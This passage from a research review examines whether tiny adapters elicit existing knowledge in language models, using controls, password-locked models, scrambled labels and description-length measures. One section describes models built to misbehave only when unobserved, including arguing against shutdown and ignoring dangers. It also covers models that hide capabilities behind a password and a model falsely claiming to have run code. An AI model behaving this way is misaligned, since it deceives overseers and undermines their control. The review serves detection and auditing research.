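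This is plausible, but the experiment changed two things at once. The supervised solutions came from somebody else, so the model also had to learn an unfamiliar way of writing. Supervised training on the model's own correct solutions would have separated the two causes. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers some evidence that it matters what the model is trained to imitate. Rank-32 adapters trained to imitate models trained with reinforcement learning matched those models on GSM8K and MATH-500. But the adapters had at least 0.27% as many parameters as the model, which would be about 19 million for a 7-billion-parameter model, so the result is weak evidence of what 13 parameters can do.

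An evaluator who tried only supervised training with 13 parameters would therefore have found about a third of the available gain.

### Is it only Qwen?

*LoRA but with Only 13 Parameters??*, a review in The Weekly Kaitchup newsletter from the week of publication, called the experiments "interesting but incomplete" and asked whether the result was "just Qwen, again". Reinforcement learning on mathematics was already known to work unusually well on Qwen models.

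Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen to reach the same performance. Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters and needed about 500 to reach 85% on GSM8K. When they trained 100 parameters in 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen averaged 74% and Llama 60%.

Kulkarni and colleagues found a sharper contrast. Training up to four parameters changed the scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points on GSM8K and MATH-500. Llama solved only 3% of the training problems at the start, against 42% for the Qwen base model, so it had few rewards to learn from. The scarce rewards don't fully explain the result, because a rank-32 LoRA adapter trained on the same problems raised Llama's greedy GSM8K score by 18.9 points. Llama could learn from these rewards, but apparently not by adjusting a few random combinations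 of its strongest directions. Kulkarni and colleagues set the learning rate by a formula and made all the matrices share every parameter, so a learning-rate sweep or a different sharing scheme might have produced better results.

Qwen's advantage may come from pretraining data that contained similar problems, or even the test questions. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility and cite a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues on contaminated data in reinforcement-learning research, but they did not test for it. All six test sets are older than the Qwen2.5 models, which came out in September 2024, so results on them cannot rule this out.

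Even with contamination, the knowledge could already have been in the model, but contamination would change what that knowledge was. If Qwen's earlier training included many similar problems, training the adapter brought out a real skill. If it included the test questions with their answers, training the adapter may have made Qwen better at recalling them, and the gain would disappear on newly written problems. We could tell these cases apart with a fresh test set, but not from the size of the adapter.

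### Did only the style change?

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed only its style, in particular by making its answers longer. In their MATH runs, models with larger adapters tended to write longer answers and earn higher rewards. Zeng and colleagues found a compatible result under full fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B already checked its work and backtracked before training, and training hardly changed these behaviors. The model seemed to benefit mainly from writing slightly longer answers.

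But longer answers may be a side effect of whatever improved the scores. Morris and colleagues did not test this directly, either by prompting the untrained model to write longer answers or by holding length fixed during training. Factors other than length could also explain the gains. The base model that Kulkarni and colleagues trained gained almost 15 points in sampled accuracy without exceeding 1,024 tokens, and its greedy score changed little, which suggests that its word choice became less random. In a smaller mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, greedy decoding tended to fall into a repetition loop. Setting two parameters raised its greedy GSM8K score from 41.5 to 68.8, presumably in large part by breaking the loop.

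Reinforcement learning can change more than a model's style. When Zeng and colleagues fully fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B, the share of its answers showing verification and backtracking rose from almost none to about half. Even with up to 128 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 13 to 30 percentage points more of the AIME and AMC problems than the original. Training seems to have brought new solutions within practical reach, which Li and Liu would call creating a capability. Nobody has shown that training only 13 parameters could do the same.

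Morris and colleagues acknowledge that all their tests are in mathematics. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) later uses TinyLoRA to change how high a robot holds an object while carrying it. This is explicitly a matter of style, and the robot was already trained to do the tasks, so the work does not test whether tiny adapters can bring out knowledge in other subjects.

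### What the 13 parameters support

TinyLoRA has much less room to store a skill than most adapters, but it is uncertain whether it matches full fine-tuning. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA's small size to calculate guarantees about performance on new problems, since such a small update can't overfit much.

Any GSM8K gain from training 13 parameters is therefore good evidence of a skill the Qwen model nearly had already. But the gain may be 15 points, 3.6 or close to zero, depending on which model was used and how the untrained model was prompted and decoded. If it is close to zero, the untrained model was already showing the skill, and there was little left to elicit. The closest replication so far suggests a small gain. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained 16 parameters on the Instruct model, its scores under greedy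 decoding changed by −0.1 points on GSM8K and −1.0 on MATH-500. Settling the question would require scoring the untrained model, the adapters and a tuned full fine-tuning run on the same checkpoint, with the same prompts and decoding, and then repeating the comparison on a model outside the Qwen family.

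## Controls: models and tasks where the knowledge is known to be present or absent

Even if an adapter matches a well-tuned full fine-tuning run on the same budget, within a margin fixed in advance, the model may have learned the task from the training data, because adapters can learn things that no pretrained model could know. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen3.6-35B to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. The network was created for the experiment, so pretraining cannot have taught the model anything about it. After training on 50,000 examples, the model explained 92% of the variation in the outputs for new inputs, compared with 27% for a linear formula. If the untrained model did no better than always predicting the average, the adapter achieved at least 92% of any gain possible with full fine-tuning.

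To interpret a match, researchers need to run the same test on cases where they already know whether the model has the skill. A positive control is a model that certainly has the skill, and a good test should detect it. A negative control is a model or task for which the skill is absent, and the test should then give a different result. Randomly initialized networks are imperfect negative controls. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that they can also learn within surprisingly small random subspaces, so success with few trained parameters is not in itself a sign of prior knowledge.

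### Recovery as the number of parameters grows

Most comparisons test an adapter at one size or a few. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead varies the number of trained parameters and measures how much of the performance gap between the pretrained and fully fine-tuned models is recovered. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands or tens of thousands recovered 95%. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the relationship. The pattern held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, and when models used more computation to answer. The parameter counts are upper bounds on the minimum, since choosing the parameters better might reduce the number needed.

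A curve carries information that a single point does not. Suppose that the curve is logistic in the logarithm of the number of trained parameters n. The recovered gap is then

G(n) = 1/(1 + (n₅₀/n)ᵏ)

where n₅₀ is the number of parameters that recovers half the gap and k sets the steepness. If 100 parameters recover half and 10,000 recover 95%, k is about 0.64. The table compares this case with an invented second task that has the same steepness but needs 100 times as many parameters.

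| Trained parameters | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 50% |
| 3 million | 99.9% | 97.5% |

A rank-1 LoRA adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model has about three million parameters. At that size, its gain is within 5% of full fine-tuning's on both tasks, so an ordinary LoRA experiment would show two matches and not reveal the hundredfold difference.

A drop in the curve at large sizes, like the collapse Kazakov and Javat saw at rank 128, can also reveal a badly trained run.

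But the curve doesn't show how small n₅₀ must be to count as elicitation. A hundred parameters might be enough to teach an answer format, which would also produce a steep early rise. To interpret n₅₀, a researcher needs the curve for a comparable task that the model certainly could not do. *Bits That Count* reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching for comparable performance, which suggests a large difference between such cases.

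### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Kane, Jiao and colleagues build such comparisons into the method that they introduce in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They look for behaviours that a model shows only in rare circumstances, which an auditor might not think to try. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour.
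2. Train the model on them, typically for 100 steps, while updating only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters.
3. Every few steps, have another language model grade how strongly the answers to held-out prompts show the behaviour.
4. Divide the score by the score the model reaches at the same step when all the trainable parameters are updated.
5. Repeat the measurement on a control model that is believed to lack the behaviour, or on the same model with a control behaviour.

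A model that already has the behaviour should need a smaller fraction p than the controls to reach a high ratio. For the models above 8 billion parameters, "all the trainable parameters" means all the parameters in a LoRA adapter, so this ratio does not compare an adapter with full fine-tuning.

Kane and colleagues first tested the method on behaviours they had planted. They trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. For example, one copy ignored stated dangers and another argued against being shut down. Each copy had a control trained to always behave well. Ten prompting attacks did not distinguish the planted models from their controls, but limited-parameter fine-tuning did, and for most behaviours the difference was largest when it updated 3–10% of the parameters. At 5%, four of the five models learned their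 own hidden behaviour almost as strongly as when every parameter was trained, but did not learn the other behaviours nearly as well. The exception was a model trained to leave lists of tasks unfinished.

They then studied behaviours that nobody had planted. Earlier research had found that Gemma3-27b-it expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation. An automated search by Chowdhury and colleagues had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code. The search had found no prompts that made the model lash out at the user in about a million attempts, or recommend hard drugs in about 920,000.

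| Model and behaviour | Earlier evidence of the behaviour | Ratio at 5% of LoRA parameters | Control behaviour first appears at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, distress | yes | 0.89 (0.60 to 1.27) | |
| Gemma, answering English questions in Greek | no | 0.00 | 10% |
| Gemma, constant references to birds | no | 0.00 | 15% |
| Qwen, claiming to have run code | yes | 0.64 (0.50 to 0.78) | |
| Qwen, lashing out | none found | 0.00 | 10% |
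| Qwen, recommending hard drugs | none found | 0.00 | 15% |

The Qwen result is more impressive because the model scored at most 1 out of 100 on all three behaviours before training. The ordinary test prompts did not indicate which behaviour would emerge first.

In a separate comparison between models, Gemma needed 15–25% of the LoRA parameters to show as much distress as it did with all of them. Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, which do not normally show this distress, scored lower at every fraction up to 25% than they did with all the LoRA parameters.

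The models and behaviours differed only when an intermediate fraction of the parameters was trained. With too few parameters, training had no effect. With all of them, even the controls learned the behaviour, and the ratio is 1 by definition. An adapter that performs as well as full fine-tuning may therefore be at the end of the range where hidden and new behaviours look the same.

### What limited-parameter fine-tuning measures

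The Greek control shows that the method detects tendencies more than knowledge. Gemma can surely write Greek when a user asks, but training 5% of the adapter did not make it answer English questions in Greek, so the test gave the same result as it would for a missing skill. Kane and colleagues say they study behaviours that a model is capable of but shows at different rates. A low score therefore does not show that a model lacks the knowledge.

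The evidence comes from the difference between target and control, not from making the adapter too small to store the behaviour. A rank-32 adapter on every matrix of a 27-billion-parameter model has over 100 million parameters, and 5% of them could hold at least 10 million bits at two bits each. Memorizing all 450 of Gemma's training examples would take only about 450,000 bits at one bit per token, even if each example were 1,000 tokens long. Using such a small fraction of the parameters mainly seems to slow training enough to make the difference between target and control visible.

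The learning rate may explain part of this slowing. Kane and colleagues list a single rate for each of their experiments on the larger models, 2 × 10⁻⁴ for one set and 10⁻⁴ for Gemma and Qwen, and do not report retuning it for each fraction. With an optimizer such as Adam, updating 5% of the parameters should at first lower the loss only about a twentieth as much per step as updating all of them. A run on a small fraction may therefore resemble a run on the whole adapter with fewer steps or a lower learning rate. The target and control train at the same rate, so this does not by itself separate them. But the fraction at which a behaviour appears depends on the rate, and different models may have different best rates. A useful check would be whether training the whole adapter at a much lower rate separates the same cases.

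Dividing by the full adapter's score also makes the result depend on when that score is measured. Gemma scored 15 for distress before training and 35 after training on 5% of the adapter. With the whole adapter, the score peaked at 61 after 20 steps and fell to 39 by the end. The published ratio divides 35 by 39, which gives about 0.90, but dividing by the peak would give only 0.57. The formula does not subtract the starting score, so the untrained model would already have a ratio of 0.38. Kane and colleagues also plot the recovered gap, which does subtract it. For distress at 5%, the recovered gap is about 83% against the final score and 43% against the peak.

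The threshold can be unstable. For Gemma, it was 15–25% of the adapter in the comparison with other models but about 5% in the comparison with other behaviours, even though the distress examples were the same.

The control behaviours may also be harder to learn for reasons other than their absence from the model. Qwen's developers probably trained it to avoid abuse and dangerous advice, which may make both harder to train in. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the examples about running code, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the other two sets, and one style may be easier for Qwen to imitate. Gemma's Greek and bird controls avoid the problem of earlier training against the behaviour, but answering in Greek is nearly all or nothing, whereas distress can increase gradually from an existing level.

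The planted behaviours are an easier case than most natural ones. Kane and colleagues installed them in the five Qwen3-8B models with LoRA, and later training may strengthen such changes unusually easily. They also tested seven models from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours built by other researchers. The method separated all seven from the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly at 10–20% of the LoRA parameters, even though the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviours. But Kane and colleagues had selected these seven from 13 because the models showed their behaviours clearly when prompted in the right way. The six they left out included models trained for flattery and for subtle political bias.

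Nobody has measured how often the method raises a false alarm or misses a hidden behaviour. The most informative fraction varied between experiments, and an auditor who doesn't know the answer would have to choose one beforehand. Trying many fractions and reporting the largest separation would make false alarms more likely.

### Password-locked models as positive controls

Researchers can check whether a test detects hidden knowledge by hiding some themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained a strong model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The model's score with the password is a target for any method that tries to recover the hidden skill without the password.

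A few good demonstrations were often enough to recover the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single demonstration often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions, where each example contains far less information, took a few hundred. Demonstrations from one subject also tended to recover performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

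The results depended on the quality of the training signal. Training on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models above Llama's own level but often left them well below their performance with the password. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden programming skill, but it did poorly on mathematics when the locked models imitated a model so weak that their answers were rarely correct and so rarely rewarded. An evaluator can therefore fail to elicit a skill that a model is known to have.

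Researchers could use the same models to test claims about adapter size. If a tiny adapter fails to unlock a skill that one of these models is known to have, its failure on an ordinary model is weak evidence that the skill is absent. If it succeeds, researchers can use the resulting curve as a reference for hidden knowledge and compare it with the curve for a model where the knowledge may or may not be present.

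That reference may be too optimistic, because an artificial lock can be easier to undo than natural latency. A locked model only has to follow a simple rule, performing well with the password and badly without it. It has also just been trained on the strong answers, so they may be much easier to elicit than a skill that pretraining left scattered among other abilities. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on the weak model's own answers, the lock sometimes loosened. Accuracy rose slightly on two of their four tasks, although the training data contained no better answers to learn from.

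Experiments with small models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers tested part of this concern. Some models learned the functions first and were locked later through fine-tuning, while others had the lock from the start of training. The models locked from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock. *The Elicitation Game* describes a tougher lock based on circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal activations. When the hidden skill was programming, only fine-tuning recovered it. A sensible positive control would include both kinds of lock, since passing only the easier test could give false confidence.

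Marosi and Antal (2026) make a more direct comparison in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained language models on chess games and compared models that had learned to escape check and then lost the skill with models that had never been trained on replies to check. When both started from the same level, the never-trained models needed 5 to 20 times as much data as the others to acquire the skill. Models that had lost the skill through training that made the correct replies less likely recovered it within 12 steps of ordinary training that included no replies to check, while the never-trained models barely changed.

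Two models with equal scores can differ greatly in what they have retained, and how much further training they need can reveal the difference. The gap did not appear in every case, however. Among 300-million-parameter models, those never trained on a grammatical skill needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as much data as those from which the skill had been removed.

### Scrambled answers

Related data can teach much of a skill even when all the directly relevant training data is withheld, so withholding that data does not guarantee a negative control. Marosi and Antal also trained chess models only on games in which no check ever occurred. When these models were first given a position with a check, the legal reply they ranked highest was the move actually played in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on all kinds of games. They often ranked illegal moves higher, but they had already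 learned a good deal about which legal reply to choose.

A scrambled-answer control avoids this problem by keeping the same questions and answers but pairing them wrongly, always in the same way. For example, France might always go with Lima and Peru with Oslo. The answer format, vocabulary and number of pairs to learn stay the same. If a model learns the true pairs much faster than the false ones, something it learned earlier must favour the true ones.

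Marosi and Antal pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model on text that included passages naming the capitals of countries, but they excluded the words that gave the answer from the training loss. They then restored the training signal at several checkpoints, using either the true capitals or a fixed scrambling of them, and counted the tokens needed to reach the same level of recall.

| Starting point | Tokens for scrambled capitals divided by tokens for true ones |
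|---|---|
| Random initialization | 1.29 |
| Step 4,096 | more than 1.4 |
| Step 8,192 | 3.9 |
| Step 12,817, the final checkpoint | 12.3 |

The two sets of facts were almost equally hard to learn from scratch. As pretraining continued, the true ones became far easier by comparison, even though the model had never been trained to produce them. This is good evidence that the model had learned the associations from the rest of its training. The comparison used one seed, but the ratio rose steadily with pretraining, which noise is unlikely to explain.

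Even from initialization, the model might need slightly fewer tokens to learn the true capitals than the scrambled ones, because it is learning from the rest of the text at the same time. Pretraining probably made the scrambled capitals faster to learn too. In the main experiment with the same seed, learning the true capitals from the final checkpoint took 1.8% as many tokens as learning them from initialization. If that figure also holds in the scrambling experiment, learning the scrambled capitals from the final checkpoint took only about a sixth as many tokens as from initialization. Fast learning from a pretrained checkpoint therefore doesn't by itself show that a model knew the facts.

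In their chess experiments, Marosi and Antal replaced the correct replies to check with a fixed scrambling of the move labels. Models trained from initialization needed the same amount of data, to within 6%, to learn the true and scrambled rules. Marosi and Antal then started from pretrained models and trained only a small part of the network, such as one layer or a low-rank adapter. Where these models reached the target level on both rules, the scrambled rule took 10 to 66 times as many tokens. For each choice of trainable part, they used the learning rate that worked best for the scrambled rule, so the comparison, if anything, understates the true rule's advantage.

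In these cases, the restricted training eventually succeeded on both rules, but one rule took more training than the other. Checking only for eventual success would have missed this difference. A researcher who claims that an adapter elicited knowledge could run the same adapter on scrambled answers and publish both learning curves, along with those for full fine-tuning.

If the model has already learned the true answers well, scrambled answers may be harder to learn than truly new ones. To learn that France's capital is Lima, the model must override the old answer as well as learn the new one. A third set about fictitious countries would help separate the advantage of prior knowledge from the difficulty of contradicting it.

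The way labels are scrambled also has to fit the task. If the "true" and "false" labels in a reading test are swapped, a model that already has the skill can learn to reverse its answers. If each label is random, the model has no rule to learn and must memorize the examples. Slow learning with random labels may only show that memorizing is harder than learning a rule, even for a model that had never seen the task.

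Random labels can still show how much of a gain depends on correct answers. The Alignment Forum post *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* tested models that had only been pretrained by putting examples with random labels in their prompts. This recovered 53–93% of the accuracy gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, so most of the gain on these datasets must have come from things such as the format of the task. Training an adapter on random labels would be a similarly easy way to check how much of an apparent gain in skill comes from learning the format.

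### Sampling before training

Researchers can also test for prior knowledge before training. A model whose most probable answer is wrong may still give the right one occasionally, so asking the same question many times can reveal knowledge that would not show up in a single answer.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, used this method with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 800 pairs of medical terms and their codes in a standard catalogue, such as "ataxia" and HP:0001251. They sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of the pair if at least one answer was correct. They then trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter for 20 passes over all 800 pairs and recorded when each correct code first became the model's most probable answer.

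| Correct samples before training | Average passes to learn the pair | Learned after 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| At least one in 50 | 2.9 | 98.4% |
| None | 11.4 | 69.7% |

Both the presence and the amount of prior knowledge mattered. Pairs that the model got right in at least 10% of samples took 1.0 passes on average, and those it got right less often took 3.4. Latent knowledge still predicted faster learning after Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi controlled for how often the terms and codes appeared in the medical literature.

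In a second experiment, they trained the model on 400 pairs from a catalogue of gene functions and tested it on pairs left out of training. Only 22 of the 379 untrained pairs that the model got wrong at the start became correct at any point, and these were concentrated among the 40 or so for which sampling had found latent knowledge. The training data did not contain these answers, so this improvement almost certainly came from what the model already knew.

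The adapter learned more than two thirds of the medical codes that the model had never produced in 50 attempts. The published percentages imply that the model showed latent knowledge of only about 8% of the pairs, so it had shown no sign of knowing roughly nine in ten of the codes it learned. Accuracy rose from 2.8% to 71.9%, and most of that rise seems to come from new knowledge. If full fine-tuning had reached the same accuracy, the match would not have shown that the model already knew the codes.

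Fifty wrong answers do not prove that a model lacks a fact. If the model answers correctly 1% of the time, all 50 samples will miss with 61% probability. Fifty misses rule out success rates above about 6% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. More samples lower this bound, but the compute needed grows in proportion.

Lucky guesses can make a model appear to have knowledge it lacks, but they matter little here because the catalogue has 18,961 entries. Even if the model always picked a valid code at random, 50 samples for each of 800 terms would produce only about two correct answers. On a four-option multiple-choice test, random guessing would answer almost every question correctly at least once in 50 samples, falsely suggesting latent knowledge. A researcher would then have to compare the share of correct answers with the 25% expected from guessing.

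Sampling also works better for single facts than for long solutions, which can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning. The exact learning times depend on the settings. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used one fixed learning rate, 10⁻⁵, which is low for LoRA. A higher rate might have shortened the learning times for both groups and changed the difference between them.

A researcher could build a control from the dataset itself by sampling the model's answers before training, separating the questions it sometimes answers correctly from those it never does, and comparing the adapter with full fine-tuning on each group. If a small adapter matches full fine-tuning only on the first group, the match is better evidence that the adapter relies on existing knowledge. If it matches on both, as an adapter with enough capacity would, the match does not show whether the model already had the knowledge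 or learned it during training.

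## Measuring how much information the training added

An adapter's size limits how much information training can add to a model, but training may add far less. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit addition problems. At Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of two bits per parameter, it could hold 4.4 million bits. Three passes over the problems raised accuracy on new ones from 77% to about 95%. To measure how much the adapter had stored about its particular training problems, Tan and colleagues calculated how many more bits it saved in predicting their answers than in predicting the answers to new problems, then subtracted the same figure for adapters trained on other problems. The result was about 193 bits, less than 0.01% of the adapter's capacity. Reinforcement learning reached the same accuracy and stored about 57 bits.

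Those figures cover only what the adapter memorized about individual sums. They exclude anything it learned about addition in general or the expected answer format, because that helped equally with new sums. Claims about elicitation mainly concern this general learning. Parameter counts, which *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* uses in the logistic curve it fits to the recovered gap, do not measure it either, so some researchers now measure it in bits.

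### Excess description length

Excess description length (EDL), the measure Donoway and colleagues propose, relies on a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the correct label a probability of p, an efficient code based on its predictions needs −log₂ p bits to transmit that label. This is also the model's loss on the label, in bits. A yes-or-no label takes one bit if the model gives each answer a probability of 50%, and 0.15 bits if it gives the right answer a probability of 90%.

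Suppose that Alice has a training set and Bob has only its questions. They start with identical copies of a model and have agreed on exactly how to train it. Alice wants Bob to end up with her fine-tuned model, and she can send him the labels instead of billions of weights:

1. Alice encodes the first label using the current model's prediction and sends it.
2. Bob decodes it with his copy of the model.
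3. Both train on that example in the same way, so their copies stay identical.
4. They repeat this for every remaining label.

Bob can make further passes over the data without hearing from Alice again. The length of her whole message is therefore the sum of the losses on the labels, each measured before the model has learned from that label.

Part of the message is noise that doesn't help with new examples. If the final model has an average loss of L_test on new examples, it would still need n × L_test bits for n new labels. Subtracting this leaves the information that training turned into better predictions:

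EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th label just before the model trains on it. On a graph of loss during the first pass, EDL is the area between the training curve and a horizontal line at the final test loss.

In this invented example, two models learn from the same eight yes-or-no labels. Both start by guessing and, after training, assign a probability of 0.90 to the right answer on new questions.

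| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner, probability of the true label | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | |
| Fast learner, loss in bits | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 2.23 |
| Slow learner, probability of the true label | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | |
| Slow learner, loss in bits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 5.67 |

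Encoding eight new labels would take 1.22 bits with either model. EDL is therefore about 1.0 bit for the fast learner and 4.5 bits for the slow one, although the two models have the same score as each other both before and after training. The fast learner may have had the skill already, or it may just be better at learning this kind of task.

### Random labels, decisive examples and rare inputs

Donoway and colleagues work through several simplified cases, including one with random labels, where EDL should be zero. A thousand four-option questions with random answers take 2 bits each to encode on the first pass, or 2,000 bits in total. The model may memorize every answer in later passes, but new random answers still take 2 bits each, so subtracting 2 bits for each of the thousand questions leaves zero. Donoway and colleagues report that EDL fell to nearly zero when they shuffled the labels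 of real tasks. EDL can be negative if training makes the model confidently wrong about new examples.

Because of the same property, EDL can be small even when training has taught the model many facts. Suppose an adapter learns hundreds of medical codes like those in Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's experiment. Codes outside the training set remain almost as hard to predict as before, so EDL is small. It would be wrong to take this as a sign of elicitation, because the adapter learned the codes in training. EDL suits skills that carry over to new examples, while the method Tan and colleagues used is better for separate facts.

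A single example can settle what a task requires. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one worked example shows which kind of answer to give. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, and only one of them predicts the label in the training example. The model gave that label a probability of 1/8, so the label provides 3 bits of information. This identifies the rule, and the model can then answer every later question correctly. A few bits of training can therefore cause a large jump in performance when the model already has the candidate rules.

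Donoway and colleagues also argue that a label with only k possible values can single out one of more than k rules while taking only log₂ k bits to encode. That can't be right under their assumptions. If only one of m equally likely rules predicts the label, encoding the label takes log₂ m bits. A surprising yes-or-no label can therefore take 3 bits if m is 8, but yes-or-no labels can't supply more than one bit each on average.

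Rare inputs have little effect on EDL. A rule that saves 3 bits on 1% of questions lowers the average loss by only 0.03 bits, so a model could learn something dangerous about an unusual kind of question while its EDL barely changed. An evaluator who cares about those questions should measure EDL on them alone.

Learning the answer format can also distort the result. A model usually learns to begin with "The answer is" long before it learns to give the right answer, so EDL per example may fall as the model learns the format and then rise as the skill develops. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer or teaching the model the format beforehand.

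Suppose a task involves 100 separate concepts that come up equally often, and one example of a concept saves 1 bit on every later question about it. The values below come from the formula Donoway and colleagues derive for this case.

| Training examples | Concepts seen | EDL, bits | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 39 | 9.0 | 0.18 |
| 179 | 83 | 53.4 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 99 | 96.0 | 0.19 |
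| 1,000 | 100 | 100.0 | 0.10 |

After ten examples, the model hasn't learned 90 of the concepts, so its loss on new questions is almost as high as it was on the training questions, and EDL is tiny. EDL grows quickly as the model learns more of the task, then levels off. Donoway and colleagues treat an early rise in EDL per example as a sign of teaching and a steady fall as a sign of elicitation.

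This test can mislead if the smallest dataset is too large. In the example above, a researcher who started with 200 examples would see only the fall and might conclude that the model already had the skill. The rise also depends on how many separate parts the model has to learn. A completely new rule that the model could learn from one example would produce a steady fall.

### Elicited and taught skills

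*Bits That Count* measures EDL on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning, and finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching. In many cases, a few bits in a single example unlocked a large share of the model's best performance. The abstract gives no figure for the difference, but Donoway and colleagues preview results from a companion study of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

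In the most convincing of these results, researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, and then measured how much information it needed for a related task. The earlier teaching cut the amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the rising curve to a falling one. Task difficulty cannot explain this, because only the model's earlier training had changed. But as with password-locked models, a skill researchers have just taught may be easier to bring out than one a model picked up incidentally during pretraining.

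*Bits That Count* also uses EDL to predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning, by comparing the information the model has to absorb with the number of trained parameters. In the results that Donoway and colleagues preview, performance dropped noticeably once EDL passed about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicited skills and about 1 bit per parameter for taught ones. An adapter with a million parameters would start to fall behind at 10,000 to 100,000 bits for an elicited skill and around a million bits for a taught one.

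The level for taught skills is not far below the 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured, so it could plausibly be a storage limit. The level for elicited skills can't be a storage limit, because the same parameters could hold at least 20 times as much information. It may instead reflect how hard it is for a very small adapter to reach a skill elsewhere in the model. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis for both levels is an open question.

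MultiNLI's labels carry at most 0.13 bits per parameter of the smaller GPT-3 adapter from 2021. By these levels, that adapter should have matched full fine-tuning on MultiNLI even if the training had taught GPT-3 the task, but nobody has measured the levels on a model of that size.

### The shortest program that does the task

A different approach measures the length of the instructions needed to get a given score from a model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to make the superficial alignment hypothesis precise. That hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues stated in 2023, holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use. Supporters had pointed to small datasets, small adapters and clever prompts as evidence,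 but had no common scale for comparing them.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a target score with that model's help. The program consists of a Python script and any data the script needs. The model's weights and standard software libraries are free. The researchers built programs in three ways:

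- A prompt program stores compressed instructions or worked examples and puts them before each question.
- A data program stores compressed training examples and trains the model on them before it answers anything. This is much like Alice's message to Bob, except that the program must include the questions as well as the labels.
- An adapter program stores the weights of a trained adapter, usually at 16 bits per parameter.

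The tests covered GSM8K, English-to-French translation and IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys verifiable instructions such as "use only lowercase". The models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. Before adaptation, all three scored below 30% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest to 72.2%. On translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 22.6 to 34.4.

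Even these lengths overstate how much information about the task the programs contained. The scripts alone took between 2,080 and 8,376 bits, so at most about 2,300 of the 4,358 bits could have been about mathematics. Prompt programs gave the best results at the shortest lengths, data programs at intermediate lengths, and adapter programs only at the longest. An ordinary adapter is therefore an inefficient way to encode the information a model needs for a task, and its size is a poor measure of how much information that is.

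Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions. The table gives the program length at which the pretrained model reached its best score.

| Pretrained model and task | Bits | Approximate file size |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, GSM8K | 5 × 10⁶ | 0.6 megabytes |
| Olmo3-7B, IFEval | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 3 megabytes |
| SmolLM3, GSM8K | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 6 gigabytes |

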